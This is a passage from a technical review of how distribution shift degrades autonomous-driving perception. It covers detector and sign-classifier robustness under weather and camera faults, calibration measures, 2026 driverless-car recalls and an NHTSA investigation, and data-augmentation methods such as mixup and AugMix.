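At night, YOLO11m's score fell by 54%, from 0.682 to 0.317. Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust detector because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, against 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m still scored higher on average in bad conditions (0.51 against 0.45), so keeping a higher percentage of its score does not make a detector the better choice. DETR did poorly even in clear weather. It usually needs longer training than the other detectors but had the same learning rate and number of training rounds, so its results are weak evidence about transformers in general.

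Each detector was also trained only once, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 in the previous section showed how much the random seed can affect results on altered images. Differences of a few points between these detectors may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between fog and night is far too large for that.

The loss depends as much on the type of object as on the weather. At night, the detectors lost 22% to 34% of their score on cars and 35% to 49% on people, but 77% to 88% on buses and 73% to 91% on trucks. In snow, they lost almost nothing on cars and 45% to 66% on buses. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences to the size, shape and lighting of the objects. They suggest that cars do well because they are large and have a distinctive structure, but size is an unlikely explanation because buses are larger than cars.

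A lack of varied training examples fits the results better. The training images contain 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, and the two rarest classes lost the most accuracy at night. Training images with few buses probably include few in deep shade or at dusk, even within daytime footage. Four classes are too few to establish this, and the bad-weather images contain so few buses and trucks that the exact losses for those classes are uncertain.

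### Small samples in the night score

The ACDC night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks, or 23%. If the trucks were independent examples, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 43%. Even the top of this range is below the 50% to 59% of trucks that the same models found in clear weather, so the loss is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The fog images contain only 23 buses, so the finding that fog does not affect buses is even weaker.

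These small samples have a large effect on the main result because mAP50 gives each class the same weight, so the 22 trucks count as much as the 2,000 cars. Buses and trucks account for 73% of the 0.365 drop in YOLO11m's mAP50 at night. If only cars and people are averaged, its loss at night is 27% instead of 54%, and the losses for all five detectors range from 27% to 39%. Both averages are valid. Equal weights make sense because missing a bus is at least as dangerous as missing a car, but they require a test with far more buses.

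The number of rain images is also odd. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661. *ACDC* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports 4,006 images of bad conditions, divided equally among four conditions, so only about 1,000 show rain. Some of the 1,661 must therefore be duplicates or images of something else. If they include clear images, the true loss in rain is larger than the table shows.

### How much of the loss is due to weather?

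The clear BDD100K images and the ACDC images differ in country, camera, streets and annotators as well as weather. The fog results suggest that these other differences matter. Faster R-CNN scored 0.600 in fog and 0.559 in clear weather, a 7% improvement that the table lists as zero loss. On trucks alone, it scored 0.61 in fog and 0.48 in clear weather, and the fog images contain 401 trucks, so a small sample alone does not explain the gap. Since fog does not make trucks easier to see, the Swiss ACDC scenes were probably easier in some other way, perhaps because they were less crowded, and this could hide a real loss from the fog.

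A matched control would separate the causes. The same detectors would also take a test on clear images from the ACDC routes and camera, which splits the total loss into two parts:

(BDD100K clear − ACDC night) = (BDD100K clear − ACDC clear) + (ACDC clear − ACDC night)

The first part on the right is the effect of the new country and camera, and the second is the effect of night. If YOLO11m scored 0.55 on clear ACDC images, its loss due to night would be 42% instead of 54%. If the Swiss scenes are easier and it scored 0.75, the loss would be 58%. Without a score on clear ACDC images as a control, the published figure may be too high or too low.

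ACDC has the images for such a test. It pairs every image of bad conditions with one of the same scene in normal conditions, and 1,503 of the normal-condition images have labels that outline individual objects, from which boxes are easy to derive. The control would compare similar scenes but not the same cars, because the traffic would differ between the two visits.

The ACDC paper includes an experiment close to this control, but for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or traffic sign. The score, mIoU, measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over 19 classes. The table gives the night-time scores of one network, DeepLabv3+, after training on different sets of images.

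| Training images | mIoU at night |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes (normal conditions, other cities) | 25.0 |
| ACDC snow | 38.0 |
| ACDC fog | 40.7 |
| ACDC rain | 46.0 |
| ACDC night | 59.2 |

Training on ACDC night images instead of Cityscapes adds 34 points. Training on ACDC images of snow, fog or rain, with no night images, adds 13 to 21 points. These images share the test images' region and camera, though they also show bad weather, which may help by itself. Very roughly, then, half of the apparent effect of night in this comparison came from something other than darkness. This may not hold for detection, but it shows how large the effect of other differences can be.

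### What training cannot restore

Some errors at night occur because the image lacks the necessary information, rather than because of empirical risk minimisation. A person in a dark coat against a dark hedge may leave no trace in the pixels, and then no training method can detect them. One can estimate how much accuracy is lost this way by training on night images and measuring the error that remains.

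*ACDC* reports such a result for HRNet, another segmentation network. Trained on Cityscapes, HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 20.6 on the ACDC night images. Trained on all four ACDC conditions, it scored 65.3 at night, 74.7 in fog, 76.3 in snow and 77.7 in rain. Training on ACDC images therefore raised the night score by about 45 points but left it 9 to 12 points below the other conditions. Since the four conditions have equal numbers of images, this gap is a reasonable first estimate of how much accuracy a network loses to darkness even after training on night images. More night images or a better network may close part of the gap.

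Traffic signs are among the classes that remain difficult. When DeepLabv3+ was trained and tested in the same condition, its overlap score for signs was between 72 and 76 in fog, snow and rain, but only 54 at night.

### Confidence in bad weather

A detector that misses more objects at night would be less dangerous if its confidence fell accordingly, because the car could slow down or hand over control. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across environments, reports that calibration often fails under distribution shift. Confidence can become too high or too low, and the error can differ by class and object size. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on simulated street scenes was poorly calibrated on real ones, while a detector trained on the real scenes was much better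 calibrated.

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated detector. They sorted the predicted boxes into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes. DETR's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in every condition tested, and the researchers conclude that these models' confidence is more reliable.

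This conclusion needs caution, because all three YOLO models had a lower calibration error in every kind of bad weather than in clear weather. Night halved their accuracy, so it would be surprising if it had really made their confidence more trustworthy. The way the error is averaged may explain the result. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes that detectors' confidences cluster near 0 and 1, and *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) repeats the criticism that the expected calibration error gives more weight to bins with many boxes.

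Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes. It gives 950 of them a confidence of 0.01, and all are wrong, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.01. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.9, but only half are right, so the gap is 0.4. The calibration error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0295, so the detector passes with an error below 0.03 even though half of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong.

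The calibration error therefore depends on the confidence threshold below which the evaluation ignores boxes. *Beyond Classification* (2023) lists this threshold as one of several unsettled choices in evaluating detectors. Two detectors that return different numbers of low-confidence boxes are hard to compare. Calibration error also covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so the 17 trucks that each YOLO model missed at night did not affect it.

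The share of objects a detector misses at a fixed confidence cut-off is a more useful measure for driving. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this with YOLOv8x, a larger YOLO model, without further training. They chose a cut-off at which the detector missed 20% of the objects in an average clear daytime image from BDD100K. At night, with the same cut-off, it missed 28% to 36%. The night images also came from BDD100K, so a change of dataset cannot explain the increase.

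Lowering the confidence cut-off brought the misses at night back to 20%, but it also produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, too many for a car to brake for. So the detector had often picked up the missed objects with low confidence, but its confidence scores no longer separated them from the background.

Taylor and colleagues also tested the detector on DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one cut-off for all four conditions, it exceeded the 20% limit only in fog, where it missed 25%. In the ACDC test, however, fog was the least harmful condition. "Fog" covers everything from light haze to near-zero visibility, so a ranking of weather conditions from one dataset may not hold in another.

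### Camera faults and traffic signs

Road tests of this kind reflect realistic conditions, but they cannot isolate one cause of lost accuracy. To do that, researchers can alter a clean image in a known way and keep its label. Nothing else changes, so any loss of accuracy is due to the alteration.

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 camera faults on three collections of traffic-sign images: the German GTSRB, the Italian DITS and BelgiumTSC. They simulated most faults at several strengths, which gave 103 altered copies of each collection. Some faults are on the lens, such as dirt, ice, raindrops, condensation and cracks. Others arise in the sensor or in image processing, such as dead pixels, missing colour and unfiltered noise.

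Three networks classified the signs: AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2. On clean images, the best network was right on 99.4% of the German signs, 99.7% of the Belgian signs and 96.0% of the Italian signs. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under some of the faults, each at its most harmful setting.

| Fault | German signs | Italian signs | Belgian signs |
|---|---|---|---|
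| Unfiltered noise | 57 | 64 | 77 |
| Too dark or too bright | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| Broken lens | 52 | 35 | 53 |
| Ice on the lens | 26 | 60 | 39 |
| Missing colour | 13 | 15 | 40 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Blur | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Dirt on the lens | 2 | 12 | 2 |

These figures are for the network that did best under each fault, so an engineer who had to choose one network in advance would often see larger losses. The task was also easier than real sign recognition. The networks sorted signs into eight or nine broad categories by shape, colour and content, so mistaking a limit of 50 for one of 80 presumably did not count as an error. But the worst brightness settings produced almost black or almost white images, and Atif and colleagues note that even people may not recognise those signs. At the mildest settings, the same fault lowered accuracy by less than 4 points on all three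 collections. A loss of 60 points at the extreme setting is therefore a poor guide to the loss at ordinary dusk.

AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks, did best under noise, ice, rain, a broken lens and extreme brightness, although it was the least accurate on clean German signs. Atif and colleagues looked for a reason with LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image most affect a network's output. In the few images they inspected, AlexNet used details from all over the sign, while InceptionV3 relied on a small area that a single scratch could cover. They suggest this difference as a likely explanation.

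A car's camera records many images of a sign as the car approaches. When a second classifier combined one network's predictions on three images of the same sign, the worst accuracy loss on German signs fell from 40 to 7 points for brightness and from 52 to 11 for a broken lens, but only to 38 for noise. On Belgian signs, the gain was small, and noise still lowered accuracy by 77 points. The German images form a sequence from an approaching car, whereas the Belgian ones come from several cameras at the same moment. Combining images helps when the errors differ between them, but helps little when a fault spoils every image in the same way.

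### Graded corruptions

Engineers can use a graded test to look for the point at which a model becomes unsafe. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested a network that steers a simulated car. They added the same number to every pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, and repeated the test for every whole number from −120 to 120. With a shift of 40, the network still followed the correct steering angle. At 80 it was at the limit, and at 120 it no longer steered. They put the limit of safe operation between 40 and 80.

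This controlled experiment gives a clear threshold for one quantity, but a uniform shift does not reproduce the uneven darkening of dusk or the glare of headlights. The network was also tested on recorded images, so a steering error did not affect the next image. In a moving car it would, and errors can build up as a result.

The best-known graded test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and frost, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The pixelated and brightened photographs on which the copies of ResNet-50 diverged came from this benchmark. Later that year, Michaelis and colleagues applied the same idea to object detection in a paper subtitled "Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming", and found large losses in accuracy.

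Such tests came early for traffic signs but stayed rare. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a collection of real and simulated sign images in challenging conditions. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) describes a 2017 student competition based on the companion dataset for detection. Entrants could not use the test images during development, and the organisers argued that existing sign datasets had too few difficult conditions to predict performance on the road. Zhao and colleagues repeated the warning in 2026, writing that high benchmark accuracy need not mean robust recognition in real driving.

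The networks tested in 2019 are now out of date, but the corruptions are still used to test newer models. *SwordBench* (2026) applied ImageNet-C to CLIP, a large network trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly only from the third level of severity under Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel at random, and only from the fourth under a related type of noise. The fifth level caused the largest losses, but *SwordBench* left it out of its main tests because corruption that severe often hides the object. Older averages over all five levels therefore combine failures to generalise with errors on images where the object is no longer visible.

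Newer models that answer questions about video also lose accuracy when the video is corrupted. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 such open models under 12 corruptions. On driving videos, snow caused the largest average loss. Accuracy often fell more on the easiest questions than on the hardest, partly because the models already did badly on the hardest ones with clean video.

Severity levels are program settings and need not match how degraded a model estimates an image to be. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving images with 12 graded corruptions, includes a baseline model that estimates how degraded each image is. Its estimates tracked severity well for underexposure (correlation 0.77), poorly for snow (0.29) and not at all for sensor noise (−0.16). Level 3 snow and level 3 noise are therefore not equally difficult in any general sense, and a result averaged over corruptions depends on how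 the dataset's designers set the levels.

Averages also hide the cases that matter most for safety. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that combine vision and language under 133 corruption settings, therefore reports the largest drop in accuracy in any setting, the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, and the largest drop at low severity. The last figure is especially useful for cars, because a mild corruption leaves a sign readable and a driver would expect the software to read it.

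## Does the problem appear in vehicles on public roads?

Image tests measure only how well a car interprets camera images. Maps, other sensors and path-planning software can compensate for a perception error, or cause a crash even when perception is correct. In 2026, driverless cars in the United States repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, one continued into floodwater, and another entered smoke from a fire. Such conditions are rare in ordinary driving, so distribution shift is a plausible cause, but the public records that document these incidents give little information about why they happened.

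Most of these records are recall reports. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update or a new limit on where they may drive.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure into lanes with active construction. Waymo also refers to "other events" without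 describing them, so these 13 events are not a complete count.

Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A network might well fail to recognise a zone if its training images contained few like it. But if the software detected the cones and rated the gap between them as safer than, say, a slow vehicle ahead, it weighed the hazards wrongly, and a perfect detector would not have prevented the error. The Phoenix events look more like a failure of recognition, and Waymo reports no tampering with the signs. A map that marked the planned closures could still have kept the cars away, though.

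Waymo changed several things at once, so the remedy does not settle the question. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more often. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

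By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next recall documents list eight such events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The next day, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

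California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department said the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

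On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, which Claims Journal covered in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Both apply to 4,488 cars, according to Rivers. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed this problem with new software before it filed the recall.

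The June update did not end the problem. The closures in autumn may have looked different from those the engineers had prepared for, a later software version may have brought back an old fault, or the cars may simply have met more closures. None of these reports gives the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate. Twenty-four failures would be a rate of 48% if the cars had met 50 closures, but about 0.05% if they had met 50,000.

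### Floodwater and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might do the same.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the software failed to detect the water, but not a contribution from distribution shift. A network that has seen few floods might underestimate the depth or report the water with low confidence, and the planning software would then receive too weak a warning. The filing gives neither the estimated depth nor the confidence. Waymo responded by restricting where and when the cars could drive if flooding was likely. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*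 (2026), NHTSA asked Waymo to amend its report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

The smoke case points more directly to perception. On 20 June, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. Zoox updated all 105 affected cars on 15 July.

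Training cannot help a car see a fire engine that smoke hides completely, but it could help the car recognise the smoke, which is visible. Zoox says the update improved the software's existing ability to detect smoke. The training images may have contained too little smoke of this density, or too few fire scenes without cones, but the filing does not describe them.

Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. But a week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars across the industry interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). That pattern includes many kinds of behaviour, so it does not show that smoke is a common cause.

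### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Waymo and Zoox cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, uses only cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA is investigating whether that software works. It opened an inquiry in October 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. The document opening that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators will also examine six more recent incidents.

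In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This is clearer evidence of a perception failure than any recall filing provides. The late warnings resemble the calibration problem in image tests.

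Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The company also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting, so the true number of relevant crashes may be higher than nine.

The latest public step is a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asks how large the training, validation and test sets were for two versions of the warning software, and how many examples in each set showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks for counts of correct and false alarms and for randomly chosen training examples. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August and would allow a direct check for gaps in the data's coverage of such conditions, at least for the part of the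 system that judges visibility.

The letter seeks comment on public statements, including a Tesla post about the size of its fleet. In the post, Tesla argues that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Mileage alone does not support this claim, because training depends on how many useful examples of a condition reach the training set with correct labels, and most of those miles show ordinary roads.

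Two features of the investigation limit what it can establish about ordinary training. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes general rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with, so the inquiry will not show whether FSD performs worse in ordinary darkness, as detectors do on ordinary night images. The agency is also examining the choice of sensors, and has requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". If glare blinded the cameras, the lack of radar may explain a missed vehicle better than the training method does, although training could still explain why FSD gave no warning.

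### What a recall filing can establish

The "Description of the cause" field is blank in the construction, flood and smoke filings. A manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles, the danger and the remedy, which it can do without explaining how a network reached a wrong answer. Summaries by the regulator, NHTSA, add little. Its letter on the construction recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), names the component only as the self-driving software and does not explain what went wrong within it.

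No filing describes the training data, so the events are consistent with distribution shift but do not prove it. To prove it, an investigator would have to compare the scenes with the training data and show that the same network does better on scenes closer to that data. To blame ERM, the investigator would also have to show that a network trained on the same images by another method handles the scenes correctly. If both networks failed, the cause would more likely be the data, the sensors or another part of the car.

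An earlier Waymo recall shows why rarity should not be the default explanation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. School buses are common on American roads, and the cars had already responded to them. A fault in the rules for moving off would explain the failures at least as well as unfamiliar images.

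### A good average and a dangerous exception

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. This is compatible with the recalls, partly because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. The figure also predates the autumn events.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn events, but that is too few events to be very reassuring. Even if each event had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no collisions in all 11.

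A rare condition also has little weight in an average. Let q be the share of miles that a fleet drives in that condition:

overall crash rate = (1 − q) × (rate in usual conditions) + q × (rate in the rare condition)

Suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and that a driverless fleet has 5 over the same distance, all in usual conditions. Suppose also that 1,000 of the fleet's miles are in closed lanes, where it has one serious crash per 1,000 miles. That is a thousand times the average human rate, but it adds only one crash. The fleet's total rises from 5 to 6, and its advantage over human drivers falls from 95% to 94%.

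ERM weights errors in the same way, so mistakes on closed lanes barely affect training if few of the images show one.

In this example the fleet still prevents 94 serious crashes, which is a strong reason to prefer it to human drivers. But road workers bear most of the added risk, and the average crash rate depends on where the cars drive. If the fleet moved to roads where one mile in 1,000 was in a closed lane, it would have about 100 crashes in closed lanes and 105 in total, more than the human drivers. Because of this distribution shift, a safety record from one mix of roads may not hold on another.

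### The same error across a fleet

In all three 2026 recall filings, the company estimated that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect. Every car with the same software has the same network weights and planning rules, so the cars will usually make nearly the same decision in nearly the same scene. A faulty batch of brake parts, by contrast, may affect only some cars of a model. Human drivers differ in experience and attention, so one driver's mistake at a confusing closure is weaker evidence that the next driver will repeat it.

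Suppose that 100 cars pass each of 100 closures, and that 1% of the 10,000 passes end in an error. If the errors are independent, there will be about one at each closure. If they depend only on the scene, all 100 cars may fail at one closure and none at the other 99. The average error rate is the same, but the road crew at that one closure is exposed to 100 errors instead of about one. Real fleets fall between these extremes because traffic, light and viewing angle change from one pass to the next.

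The five Phoenix events on 19 April and the seven Bay Area events on 18 May fit this pattern but do not prove it, because Waymo does not say how many separate closures were involved or how many cars passed them safely. Repeated errors at one closure are also weaker evidence than the same number at different places, just as repeated images of one sign are weaker evidence than images of different signs.

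Identical software also makes repairs faster. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the event, whereas human drivers cannot learn from one another's mistakes that quickly. But an update can spread a new error just as fast, so engineers need to test each version on rare conditions before they release it.

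## How far do data augmentation and wider data collection help?

If a car fails in smoke because its training images contained too little smoke, the obvious remedy is to add more smoky images. Engineers can alter the images they already have, which is data augmentation, or collect new ones on the road. Either way, they change only the data and still train by ERM. Augmentation is cheaper, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach to making networks robust to image corruptions.

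### ERM on an enlarged distribution

Ordinary training computes the loss on exactly n images. Augmentation replaces each image with a spread of altered versions, such as slightly rotated, darker or noisier copies, which all keep the original label. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, describe this with an older principle called vicinal risk minimisation. Let ν(x̃ | xᵢ) be the distribution of altered versions of the image xᵢ. Training then minimises

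R̂_aug(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ ℓ(h(x̃), yᵢ) ], with x̃ drawn from ν(x̃ | xᵢ)

In practice, the software draws a fresh altered copy each time it uses an image.

With augmentation, the guarantee for ERM still holds, but for images drawn from P and then altered in the same way as the training images. The n in the formula is still the number of original images, because altered copies of one image are not independent. A thousand rotated copies of each sign can teach a network about rotation, but they do not narrow the margin of error. Whether augmentation helps at night depends on how closely the altered images resemble real images taken at night.

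Augmentation can also break the link between a spurious feature and the label. In the invented example with two speed limits, the scenery matched the label in 95% of images and the symbol gave the right answer in 90%, so ERM followed the scenery. Suppose that an engineer cuts out the signs in a share p of the images and pastes them onto random scenery, which matches the label half the time. The overall match is then

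0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p = 0.95 − 0.45p

This falls below 90% when p exceeds one ninth, and above that value the best single rule is to follow the symbol. The engineer then gives up some accuracy on roads like those in training in exchange for protection on other roads.

The calculation assumes that the network cannot distinguish pasted images from genuine ones. If the pasted signs have hard edges or the wrong lighting, a large network can learn to classify pasted images by the symbol and genuine ones by the scenery. Pasting every sign, including those that land on suitable scenery, removes this clue, but any spurious feature inside the cut-out, such as a colour cast from one camera, remains.

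Style transfer applies the same idea to texture. It repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting but largely keeps the shapes, so texture no longer predicts the label. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 62.3% on corrupted images and from 77.4% to 78.9% on clean images.

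### Mixup

Mixup blends two training images and their labels. Zhang and colleagues define it as

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where the two examples are drawn at random and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a 50 sign and an 80 sign become a double exposure labelled 70% "50" and 30% "80". A setting α controls the blending. At α = 1 every λ is equally likely, and as α approaches 0 mixup turns back into ERM.

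Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks with and without mixup. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the error of a small residual network from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, it lowered the error of ResNet-50 from 23.6% to 22.1% when training lasted 200 passes through the data, but by only 0.2 points when training lasted 90 passes.

They also tested memorisation by randomly relabelling 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. The ERM network learned almost all of the wrong labels and had a test error of 16.6% at the end of training. The mixup network learned only a minority of them and had a test error of 6.4%. Mixup trains the network on constantly changing blends of images, which are harder to memorise than fixed images.

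Mixup may not cure the memorisation of exceptions described earlier, because those exceptions have correct labels, and a network that fails to memorise them may get them wrong. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared mixup with ordinary augmentation on Waterbirds, the test with birds on misleading backgrounds, using seven pretrained networks. Mixup raised the average worst-group accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.9%.

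Their results also include a much larger jump, from 63.7% with plain ERM to 80.7% with random crops and mirroring. However, the augmented runs also used equal numbers of images from each group in every batch. This balancing probably accounts for most of the gain, because cropping and mirroring barely affect the link between bird and background.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which mixup changes which model is best. The input is −1 or 1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. ERM fits a logistic curve that matches both frequencies. At an input of 0.5, which occurs only in blends, the curve predicts a probability of 63.4%, but the blended labels average 62.5%. Training with mixup therefore produces a slightly flatter curve, which no longer matches the frequencies at the original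 points. This conflict usually disappears for more flexible models. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the empirical risk, but proves that it succeeds under mild conditions.

### AugMix and its successors

A single kind of alteration may teach a network only about that alteration, while a long series of them can ruin the image. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced, seeks variety without much damage:

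1. Make three copies of the image and pass each through its own chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered version, and penalise the network if its predictions for the original and the two altered versions differ.

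The loss for one image is

ℓ(h(x), y) + c · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

where p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three versions and c sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average divergence of the three predictions from their mean. If a network that knows only two signs gives "50" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.14. If all three predictions are equal, it is 0. The label enters only through the unaltered image.

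Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and excluded overlapping operations, such as blur, noise and contrast changes, from its augmentations. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%, compared with 23.5% for mixup. For one of these networks, most of the gain came from the variety added by random chains of operations, which alone reduced the error from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0%. Mixing the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 11.2%.

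AugMix also improved calibration. The average calibration error on corrupted images was 23.0% with standard training, 11.4% with mixup and 8.5% with AugMix. On clean images, mixup raised the error from 5.7% to 13.9%, probably because blended labels discourage confident answers even when confidence is justified.

Newer methods now outperform AugMix. The table gives the accuracy that Siedel and colleagues measured on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. Training for all the networks also included random crops and mirroring. The last column gives accuracy on corruptions chosen to differ from the standard ones.

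| Added to training | Clean images | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 68.3% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| AugMix | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| NoisyMix | 67.8% | 40.9% | not given |
| Synthetic images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength, and NoisyMix combines AugMix with noise and blending inside the network. TrivialAugment is simpler than AugMix but did better in every column. Part of its lead on the standard corruptions may come from overlap with the test, since its usual operations include brightness and contrast changes.

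The method in the last row also uses a million images from a generative model. Training with it took 2.6 times as long per pass through the data as training without it. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, which overstates the typical performance of all of them. The gain was smaller for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on corrupted images rose from 54.6% to 62.0%.

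Adding more augmentation can reduce accuracy. When Siedel and colleagues added mixup and CutMix to their combined method, accuracy on TinyImageNet fell by 2.7 points on both clean and corrupted images.

### Rendered and generated weather

General-purpose alterations do not look much like weather. Fog is the easiest condition to render because its optics are simple. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compute each pixel of a foggy image as

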